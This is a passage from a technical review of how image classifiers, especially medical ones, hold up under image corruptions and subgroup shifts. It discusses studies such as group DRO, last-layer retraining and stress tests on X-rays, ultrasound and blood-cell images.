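ViT-B, a mid-sized Vision Transformer, lost about a third as much as ResNet-50, although the two were only 3.5 points apart on unaltered pictures. AlexNet also held up better than ResNet-50, the reverse of their order on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may matter. Batch normalisation is another possible cause, because ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 rely on stored averages from the training pictures, while AlexNet, ViT-B and the standard form of VGG16 do not. Recomputing the averages on corrupted pictures would test this, but the paper reports no such test.

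The paper gives the number of training images in each dataset but not the number of test images. Its averages weight every dataset equally, so the breast ultrasound dataset, with 546 training images, counts as much as a cell image dataset with 165,466.

### Augmentation and the size of the training set

Di Salvo and colleagues then used the same corruptions as data augmentation. For each training picture, the software randomly picks either no corruption or one corruption and its strength, from level 1 to 5. They compared this with RandAugment, which picks from a general list of edits and does not adjust their strength to the imaging method.

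A network has an advantage when it is tested on the same corruptions it trained on, so they also ran a stricter test. They divided the corruptions into families, such as noise, blur and colour, and tested a network on each family after training it only on the others. The table groups their 12 collections by the number of training pictures and averages the results within each group. The scores are AUCs, multiplied by 100, for the small network ResNet-18 on corrupted pictures.

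| Training pictures | AUC without augmentation | RandAugment | Matched corruptions, unseen family | Matched corruptions, all families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 546 to 7,007 | 76.8 | +5.7 | +6.6 | +12.5 |
| 11,959 to 34,561 | 92.8 | +3.1 | +2.2 | +6.2 |
| 78,468 to 165,466 | 82.7 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +9.0 |
| All 12 collections | 84.1 | +3.9 | +4.0 | +9.2 |

When the network had trained on every corruption family, AUC rose by 9.2 points. When the tested families were left out of training, it rose by only 4.0, so more than half of the benefit came from training on the kinds of corruption used in the test. This stricter version barely beat RandAugment on average, doing better on five collections, worse on six and the same on one. These results support the explanation that augmentation mainly protects against corruptions similar to those in training.

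Knowing the equipment is still useful, because a hospital whose slides often contain air bubbles can train a classifier on such slides. The 9.2-point gain is then the better estimate of the improvement to expect, though it does not reliably predict performance on faults that nobody anticipated.

The smallest collections gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, whereas the middle group started at 92.8. A chest X-ray collection with 78,468 training pictures started at 66.2 and gained 10.1 points, more than the 8.5 points gained by the retina collection with 1,080 pictures. To separate the effect of size from that of difficulty, researchers would have to train on samples of different sizes from the same collection.

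### When AUC stays the same and the errors change

An average over corruptions does not show which errors increase. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) measured sensitivity and the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) as well as AUC. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on 38,240 other CheXpert X-rays and about 55,000 from a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. They also trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs from five sites and tested them on about 21,000 more.

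The study increased and decreased brightness, contrast, gamma and sharpness, and added blur. All of these changes can result from exposure, focus or the software that prepares a picture for display. The study did not add noise, so it does not cover the most direct effect of a low X-ray dose.

AUC stayed nearly constant in most of the tests, but at a fixed threshold, sensitivity and the false-positive rate rose or fell together, more for some diseases than for others. The two transformer networks were much more stable than the two convolutional ones, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34. The Vision Transformer lost much of this stability when Islam and colleagues trained it without ImageNet weights, so its design is not the only reason for the difference. The random seed may also contribute, as it did for the retinopathy classifiers that differed on a new camera.

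Islam and colleagues also compared patient groups. On unaltered X-rays, AUC differed by no more than 0.03 between groups, but altering the images revealed differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate, including for Black patients, who make up 7% of CheXpert. Training on images with altered brightness, contrast and gamma made DenseNet-121 more stable under those changes, but with some network designs it made results worse for women. The study charts these shifts without giving exact values, so it is hard to tell how many patients they would affect.

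AUC depends only on how the scores rank the patients, so it can stay the same while the errors change. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and diseased patients' scores follow the same curve with a mean of 2. The threshold is 1. A new scanner then produces slightly brighter images, which raises every score by 0.8.

| | Old scanner, threshold 1 | New scanner, threshold 1 | New scanner, threshold 1.8 |
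|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 96% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 42% | 16% |

Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the old scanner leads to 84 correct alarms and 143 false ones. The new scanner with the old threshold leads to 96 correct alarms and 379 false ones.

Raising the threshold by 0.8 restores the old results. More generally, if the change turns each old score $s$ into $h(s)$, where $h$ is the same increasing function for every patient, then moving the threshold from $t$ to $h(t)$ gives every patient the same result as before. This is because $h(s)$ is above $h(t)$ exactly when $s$ is above $t$.

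A single threshold does not work when the change affects some patients more than others. Suppose a hospital uses an old scanner and a new one, and sends half its patients to each. A compromise threshold of 1.4 catches 73% of diseased patients on the old scanner and 92% on the new one, with false-positive rates of 8% and 27% respectively. The hospital needs a separate threshold for each scanner. The AUC for all patients together falls only from 0.92 to 0.91, so the problem is easy to miss.

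A new threshold also cannot help when the scores of healthy and diseased patients move closer together. If the gap between the two means shrank from 2 to 1, the AUC would fall to 0.76. A threshold halfway between the means would then give only 69% sensitivity and 69% specificity, and any other threshold would raise one and lower the other.

Islam and colleagues did not reset the thresholds, so it is unclear how much doing so would have reduced the change in errors. The stable AUCs suggest a large reduction, at least within one patient group and under one kind of image change. A hospital needs images with confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner to find the right threshold.

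### Noise and blur on a small fracture

The scaphoid is a small wrist bone, and a fracture in it can appear as a faint line. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues tested a fracture classifier on 640 X-rays from one hospital system in Taiwan, about 46% of which showed a fracture. They cropped each X-ray to the bone and applied many kinds of change. The table shows some of the results, with specificity calculated from the published accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and sensitivity.

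| Change | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 2 | 89.1% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 6 | 77.3% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| Coloured noise, standard deviation 6 | 82.2% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 84.1% | 61.7% |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 91.2% | 64.1% |
| Strongest local contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 53.9% | 96.8% |
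| Screenshot at low resolution | 78.1% | 88.1% | 69.6% |

The noise levels are on the 0 to 255 scale. A standard deviation of 6 is less than a third of the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, but it lowered this classifier's accuracy by 15 points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which weak noise hid a small, faint lesion but not a dog. The drop does not prove that the noise destroyed the information, because the classifier had not trained on noisy pictures and might have coped with them if it had.

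Grey noise adds the same random number to all three colour channels of a pixel, while coloured noise adds a different one to each. Lin and colleagues suggest that coloured noise did less damage because the classifier had trained only on grey pictures. A simpler explanation is that independent noise partly cancels if the network gives the three channels about equal weight, which reduces the noise's effective strength by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, from 6 to about 3.5. Grey noise is the realistic kind for an X-ray, which has only one channel.

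The study did not test brightness directly. Its closest test changed how the software converts the original X-ray files from 4,096 grey levels to 256. This conversion can slightly brighten or darken the whole picture. Accuracy hardly changed, from 92.0% to 91.9%, but this result doesn't show how larger changes in exposure would affect it.

Local contrast enhancement, a common way to make X-rays easier for people to read, caused the classifier to miss nearly half of the fractures, while specificity rose. Accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, partly because the decision threshold was no longer suitable. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would raise accuracy to about 84%. Accuracy also fell to 77% under the strongest grey noise, but there the same calculation gives only about 80% with a better threshold, so most of that loss comes from scores that no longer separate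 fractured bones from healthy ones.

The screenshots are the most realistic test, because doctors in an emergency department may share a picture of a screen when they cannot get the original file. Accuracy on the three sets of screenshots was 78.1%, 82.8% and 86.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the loss to low resolution and advise zooming in on the bone before taking the screenshot.

Compression lowers accuracy more than the paper's text implies. After the strongest compression, accuracy is 76.6% in the results table but above 81% in the text. At the next strongest setting, it is 86.1% in the table but 90% in the text.

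### Noise in breast ultrasound

In a breast ultrasound study, better accuracy came with more missed cancers. Researchers tested a small custom network and the pretrained Inception v3 on a public collection of 780 scans from 600 patients, which doctors had labelled as normal, benign or malignant. They added Gaussian, Poisson (photon) and speckle noise at three strengths. On clean scans, Inception v3 was about 91% accurate and found 83% of malignant cases. Poisson noise at the highest strength lowered its accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

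Training on images with matching noise raised the custom network's accuracy under severe Gaussian noise from about 46% to 72%. But sensitivity to malignant cases fell for both networks. Overall accuracy can hide this loss when most scans are benign or normal.

These figures may be too high even for clean images. The dataset includes masks, which are drawings that outline each lesion, and the researchers used them as extra images to classify. They did not keep each scan and its mask together when they split the data, so one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Masks are also unusually easy to classify, because an empty mask means the scan is normal. The test therefore partly measures how well a network classifies drawings it would never receive in a clinic.

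Speckle is the most realistic of the three kinds of noise, and it changed overall accuracy less than the other two. Poisson noise comes from counting photons, which an ultrasound machine does not do. However, researchers disagree on which kinds to test. *Noise-robustness test for ultrasound breast nodule neural network models as medical devices* cites earlier work that found salt-and-pepper, speckle, Gaussian and Poisson noise in ultrasound images. The study, which trained nine networks on 8,617 scans, tests the first three. Di Salvo and colleagues use only speckle.

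### A malaria classifier that failed at low contrast

Changes in brightness and contrast can have very different effects, even though they seem similar. Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, built a classifier that decides whether a red blood cell contains malaria parasites. It uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. Software finds dark spots in the cell and measures five features, such as their size and colour strength, which the random forest takes as input. The test set has 5,643 cells from 40 patients, none of whom contributed cells to training.

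| Change | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 91.7% | 97.0% |
| Brightness × 0.7 | 94.2% | 90.7% | 97.8% |
| Brightness × 1.3 | 92.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Contrast × 0.7 | 51.5% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Contrast × 1.3 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 15 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 97.9% |
| Strong blur | 55.0% | 95.2% | 12.7% |

Reducing brightness to 0.7 times the original lowered accuracy only from 94.29% to 94.15%. Reducing contrast to 0.7 times the original made the classifier label every infected cell, and all but about 10 of the 2,747 healthy cells, as infected. Accuracy was still above 50% because slightly more than half of the cells were infected.

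Al Kafi and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the software finds spots. It marks any pixel whose green value is more than 5 below the average of its neighbourhood. Reducing contrast makes a spot less distinct, and they argue that this leads to false spots all over the cell.

This explanation is incomplete, because dimming an image shrinks the same differences. If a spot is 20 below its surroundings, multiplying either the brightness or the contrast by 0.7 reduces the difference to 14, which is still well above the cutoff of 5. Yet only the contrast change was harmful.

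The black surround of each picture is a better explanation. The software treats every pixel with a grey value above 10 as part of the cell. Multiplying brightness by 0.7 leaves black at 0. Reducing contrast by the same factor normally moves every value 30% of the way towards an average, so if that average is 120, black rises to 36 and the software would treat the surround as part of the cell. The surround is much darker than the cell next to it, so the software could then detect the edge as a large spot. Strong blur could have the same effect by spreading light from the cell into the surround. Al Kafi and colleagues did not test this, and their paper does not give the formula for the contrast change.

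If this explanation is right, the failure may be less likely in a clinic. The empty part of a slide looks bright under an ordinary microscope, so the black background must come from the software that cut out the cells. A microscope with poor contrast would change the cells before that step and leave the added black at 0. The brightness result is also limited because all the pictures come from one collection with one staining and imaging procedure.

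Compression had an irregular effect. Accuracy fell to 85.7% at a quality setting of 30 but only to 89.9% at 10, the strongest compression tested, so a test at that level alone would have missed the larger loss. Al Kafi and colleagues also trained three neural networks that were 97% accurate on unaltered cells but did not test them on altered ones, so the study does not show whether neural networks would have the same problem with contrast.

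### Pretrained models for medical images

Many developers now start with a large pretrained model and train only a small model on top of it. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four pretrained encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They kept the encoders fixed and trained small classifiers to detect 14 findings from the embeddings of 78,468 chest X-rays. Three encoders were pretrained on medical images and one, I-JEPA, on ordinary photographs. The table gives AUC on 1,000 test X-rays at the strongest settings.

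| Encoder | Unaltered | Brightness × 2.2 | Gaussian noise, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The medical encoders were robust to noise but not to brightening, while the opposite was true of I-JEPA. Neither change, at the strength tested, is realistic for an X-ray machine. Brightening by a factor of 2.2 turns every pixel value above 115 into 255, and the noise has a standard deviation of half the brightness range, more than at the strongest noise level in ImageNet-C.

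The classifiers were also weak before any corruption. CheXWorld's AUC was 0.58, and chance is 0.5, so it had little room to fall. A simpler classifier on I-JEPA's embeddings reached 0.75 on clean images, which suggests that the classifiers in the corruption tests were far from the best possible. When Mansur and colleagues trained those classifiers further on clean and altered images together, I-JEPA's average AUC on altered images reached 0.68, higher than its earlier score on clean ones. Part of that gain probably came from better training in general.

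Mansur and colleagues also measured how much a corruption changed the embedding. For two of the medical encoders, the embedding changed most when brightness was multiplied by 0.3. The researchers call this the mildest brightness setting, but it removes 70% of the brightness. AUC fell further at the brightest setting, so a large change in the embedding does not reliably indicate a large loss of accuracy.

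A separate test compared simple classifiers trained with all of the labels and with only 1% of them, or about 785 X-rays. I-JEPA's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and X-WIN's from 0.67 to 0.55, while CheXWorld and RadJEPA both scored 0.60 with 1%. The test images were unaltered, so this measures how many labelled scans an encoder needs, not how well it handles corruption. X-WIN had the largest loss with few labels, even though it had the smallest average loss under the image changes.

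In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models that accept images and text, using 12 general kinds of image change and 28 specific to medical equipment, such as streaks from metal implants in CT scans. They did not test ordinary classification. The closest task was answering questions about an image, which they tested along with two other tasks on a sample of 500 items.

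Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of the questions correctly on clean images, the most of the five models, but its accuracy fell 36.1 points on altered ones. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell about 6 points from 50.0%, and that of MedGemma, a medical model, fell 3.1 points. Newer versions have since replaced the general-purpose models, so the individual scores are less useful than the finding that the most accurate model on clean images was also the least stable.

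Losses were larger when a model had to locate something in an image. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma 1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. Cui and colleagues had adapted both models to this task with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They partly blame LoRA for the losses. Their evidence is stronger for models that outline organs and lesions, where they compared several training methods. Overlap with the correct outline fell by an average of 0.048 in models trained with LoRA and 0.025 in models with all parameters trained. They did not compare training methods on the location task, which may simply be more sensitive to image quality.

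Cui and colleagues adjusted the strengths of different image changes using the structural similarity index (SSIM) to make them comparable. SSIM compares two pictures region by region and equals 1 when they are identical. Images with similar SSIM can still differ in how hard they are to classify. In Lin and colleagues' fracture study, four changes each had an average SSIM between 0.91 and 0.94, but accuracy was 76% with blur, 86% with JPEG compression, 87% with grey noise and 89% with local contrast enhancement.

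### The probability that one picture fails

The studies above report averages over many pictures. A doctor may instead want to know how likely the prediction for one patient is to survive ordinary variation in the image. Probabilistic robustness measures this. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and a distribution $T$ of possible changes, it is

$$PR(x) = P_{t\sim T}\big(f(t(x)) = y\big)$$

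A value of 0.9 means the classifier is right for 90% of randomly chosen changes. The average of $PR(x)$ over all pictures equals the corruption robustness of Hendrycks and Dietterich if $T$ covers the same corruptions. The individual values contain more information, because an average of 0.9 could mean either that every patient has a 10% risk of a wrong result or that the classifier is always wrong for one patient in ten and always right for the rest.

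Probabilistic robustness is also less strict than formal verification, which allows no failures. The linear classifier from earlier had a score of 2 and weights that added up to 10, so darkening by more than 0.2 flipped its prediction. If brightness changes are spread evenly between −0.25 and +0.25, a tenth of them are below −0.2, and $PR(x)$ is 0.9. A verifier would report only that the classifier fails on the picture somewhere in that range.

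To measure how reliably a classifier handles changes to a picture, researchers draw changes at random, apply each one to the picture, and count how often the classifier is right. If it is right on 900 of 1,000 draws, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If it makes no errors in $n$ draws, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 draws. Lin and colleagues' classifier takes 6 to 8 milliseconds per picture, so testing 300 changes to each of their 640 X-rays would take less than half an hour. More draws make the estimate for each picture more precise, but they don't add patients to the test set.

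The result also depends on $T$. The even spread from −0.25 to +0.25 is convenient but may not match any real scanner. Suppose a hospital measured its own equipment and found that brightness followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Darkening by more than 0.2 would be more than four standard deviations from the mean, and the failure rate for the same picture and classifier would be 0.003% instead of 10%.

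## Experiments that change the subgroup mix

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share, so the effect of a new mix is simple to calculate. If group $g$ has share $\beta_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g \beta_g a_g$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate in group A and 60% accurate in group B. If the mix is 95% A and 5% B, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60 = 93.25%. If the mix is 60% A and 40% B, the same classifier's overall accuracy is 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 60 = 81%. With two groups, the drop in overall accuracy equals the increase in group B's share multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups, which here is 0.35 × 35 = 12.25 points. A classifier that is equally accurate in both groups has the same overall accuracy under any mix.

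### Guarding against every possible mix

Developers rarely know what mix of groups a classifier will meet. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore look for the classifier with the lowest loss under the least favourable mix. Let $L_g$ be a classifier's average loss in group $g$. Its loss under a mix is the weighted average $\sum_g \beta_g L_g$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the whole mix consists of that group. So

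$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g L_g = \max_g L_g$$

A developer who wants protection against every mix therefore only has to minimise the loss of the worst group.

This protection can lower overall accuracy in practice, because a mix made up entirely of the worst group may never occur. Suppose another classifier is 85% accurate in group A and 80% in group B. In the 95:5 mix it scores 84.75%, 8.5 points below the original classifier. It scores higher overall only when group A makes up less than two thirds of the pictures. A hospital where group B is always a small minority would make fewer errors in total with the original classifier, but the error rate for patients in group B would be 40% instead of 20%.

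### The four types of shift

Yang and colleagues describe a picture $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

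These factors are the evidence from the object itself, the evidence from the attribute, and how common the label is. Yang and colleagues assume that the evidence from the object stays the same between training and use. They define the four types of shift mentioned earlier in terms of the attribute and the label:

- **Spurious correlation:** An attribute goes together with a label in training but not in use. In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women, so a network can learn to count a male face as evidence against "blond".
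- **Attribute imbalance:** An attribute is rare in training for every label. For example, only 2% of the cat pictures and 2% of the dog pictures might show snow.
- **Class imbalance:** A label is rare in training. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is three times as likely in diseased patients as in healthy ones. If half the training patients are diseased, the shadow implies a 75% probability of disease. If a tenth are, it implies only 25%.
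- **Attribute generalisation:** An attribute is absent from training, like the dog breeds that *BREEDS* holds back for testing.

In the snow example, snow is equally rare for both animals, so it gives no evidence about the label. The middle factor is then 1, and the formula alone predicts no error. The network can still do badly on snowy pictures because it was trained on few of them and may not have learned what an animal looks like in snow. Reweighting its existing features would not fix that.

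Real datasets usually combine several types of subgroup shift. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance together in Waterbirds, the most common test dataset in this field.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds of land or water. The network classifies each bird as a landbird or a waterbird, and 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

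| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures (95%) correctly, but it would misclassify every picture in the two minority groups. CelebA's smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The average accuracies use the training mix.

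| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Groups drawn equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

With ordinary training, the CelebA network was 95% accurate on average but misclassified more than half the images in its weakest group. Sampling training images equally from every group recovered most of that group's lost accuracy but lowered average accuracy by about 2 points.

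Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, directly minimises the loss of the worst group. It gives each group a weight $q_g$ and updates the weights throughout training:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta L_{h}}}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The network's parameters then change in the direction that lowers the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weaker group's weight rises to 52.5% after one update. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 73% after ten. As the weaker group improves, its weight stops growing.

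Group DRO scored 3.4 points higher than equal sampling on Waterbirds and 5.6 points higher on CelebA. These leads are only about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors, based on the errors Sagawa and colleagues report. The evidence that either method beats ordinary training is much stronger.

### Why group DRO needs a restraint on memorising

Group DRO failed at first because large networks can memorise their training pictures, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group. Group DRO then has almost nothing to rebalance, even though the network may still do badly on new pictures from the rare group.

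Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways to prevent memorisation. The first adds a penalty, $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, to the loss to keep the network's parameters $\theta$ small. For Waterbirds, they raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1. The second stops training early. The table shows accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds.

| Setting | Ordinary, training pictures | Ordinary, test pictures | Group DRO, training pictures | Group DRO, test pictures |
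|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

A network trained with a strong penalty cannot memorise every picture, so it has to lose accuracy on some of them. Ordinary training loses it in the rare group, where errors hardly affect the average loss, so the penalty lowers worst-group accuracy. Group DRO preserves accuracy in the rare group, and that accuracy carries over to new pictures. On CelebA, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% in the standard setting. With the strong penalty, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

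Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

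### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested what an ordinary network learns from Waterbirds, then found a method that needs fewer of these labels. For the test, they trained networks on versions of the data with different shares of matching backgrounds and evaluated them on the usual pictures and on birds on a plain grey background.

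| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned what the birds look like, but it gave the background too much weight.

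The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that weights the features computed by the earlier layers. Suppose a waterbird contributes +1 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −1.5. A waterbird on land then scores −0.5, and the network classifies it as a landbird. If the weight on the background were zero, the score would be +1. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores of real networks on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

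Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, then discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The background carries no information about the bird in this set, so using it would not make the new layer more accurate there. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) identifies DFR's main assumption, that ordinary training already captures the useful features well and independently of one another.

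DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each dataset. The balanced set came from the validation images, which developers normally use to choose training settings. Waterbirds has only 1,199 of these. Retraining the last layer on the original training images worked less well, perhaps because the network had already memorised them.

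*Mind the GAP* refined the retraining step in 2024. Its method gives rare groups more weight than balance requires, and favours parameters that still work when changed slightly in a harmful direction. Retraining the last layer this way gave worst-group accuracies of 93.2% on Waterbirds and 90.2% on CelebA. Without the protection against harmful parameter changes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 83.2%, but average accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1%.

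Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never computed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network relied on the digit alone and got every picture in the worst group wrong. Retraining the last layer did not recover the vehicle accurately in that case, but it did when the digit matched the vehicle in 99% or 95% of training pictures. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes in later layers. Training the new classifier on selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

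The method also does little to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on a mix of ImageNet photographs and copies with altered textures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 39.8% to 40.7%.

### Choosing the minority's share

Waterbirds has one fixed training mix, so it does not show how performance changes as a minority shrinks. *MetaShift* varies the minority's share in its cat-and-dog task. The training set always has 1,700 pictures, and animals in their less usual setting (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) make up 12%, 6% or 1% of it. At 1%, there are only 17 such pictures.

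| Minority share in training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | CDANN, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 62.5% |

CDANN trains the network to compute features that look alike across settings. Reducing the minority's share from 12% to 6% hardly affected ordinary training, but reducing it to 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by another 14 points.

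The differences between methods are too small to rank them. The balanced test set has 576 pictures, 144 in each of the four groups, so accuracies of 71.5% and 70.1% within one group differ by two pictures. CDANN's largest lead over ordinary training is nine pictures. The software's version of ordinary training also draws extra pictures from rare groups, which may make the baseline stronger than usual.

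MetaShift also tests settings that are absent from training. The cats in the training pictures were always with sofas or beds, and the 129 test pictures showed dogs with shelves. A classifier trained in the ordinary way recognised 84.4% of the test dogs when the training dogs were with cabinets or beds, but only 24.0% when they were with boats or surfboards. With boats or surfboards, it mistook the other test dogs for cats, probably because it had learned to associate indoor settings with cats. None of the four robust methods produced a classifier that recognised more than 34.1% of the dogs in this hardest case.

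### New subtypes of known classes

*BREEDS* groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes, then randomly assigns half of each class's subtypes to training and the rest to testing. In Living-17, one of its four tasks, the network learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and is tested on polar bears and brown bears. All the images come from ImageNet, so differences in how datasets were collected cannot explain the drop in accuracy on the unseen subtypes.

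Six network designs, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases when tested on new subtypes. Networks that were more accurate on familiar subtypes also kept a larger share of their accuracy on new ones. Retraining the last layer on images of the new subtypes recovered part of the loss, but networks trained entirely on those subtypes did better, so the features from the original training were useful but incomplete.

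The researchers also tested people to check that the task was fair. Participants saw 20 pictures from each of two unnamed classes, then sorted 12 new pictures into the same two groups. New subtypes lowered their accuracy only slightly, and in two of the four tasks the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar subtypes but less accurate on new ones.

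The comparison somewhat favours people, because they have seen dogs and bears all their lives, while the network had to learn both from the training pictures. Leaving out the class names prevents participants from relying on the name alone, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

Training with Gaussian noise, random blank patches or adversarial changes helps against corruptions, but here it raised the share of accuracy that models kept after the shift by a few percentage points at most. These gains sometimes came with lower accuracy on familiar subtypes.

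### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

These experiments use different settings and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models using 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Six datasets contain everyday photographs or altered versions of them, three contain chest X-rays and three contain text. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of training settings, chose the one that performed best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds.

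Their main comparison assumes that nobody has labelled the attributes, as is usual in practice. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so group DRO minimises the loss on the worst class. CRT, or classifier retraining, trains a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Shifts present | Ordinary | Group DRO | CRT | DFR |
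|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6% | 68.3% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Attribute, class | 41.7% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | Spurious, attribute, class | 50.1% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Attribute | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
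| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | Attribute, class, unseen | 35.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | Unseen | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Living-17 | Unseen | 27.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Average of all 12 | | 59.9% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 66.2% |

The largest gains are on datasets with spurious correlations or class imbalance. On CheXpert, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points without using information about patient groups. On MIMIC-CXR, where the only shift is attribute imbalance, all three methods did slightly worse than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods also fail on unseen attributes. That is true on average, though a few gained 3 to 5 points on Living-17.

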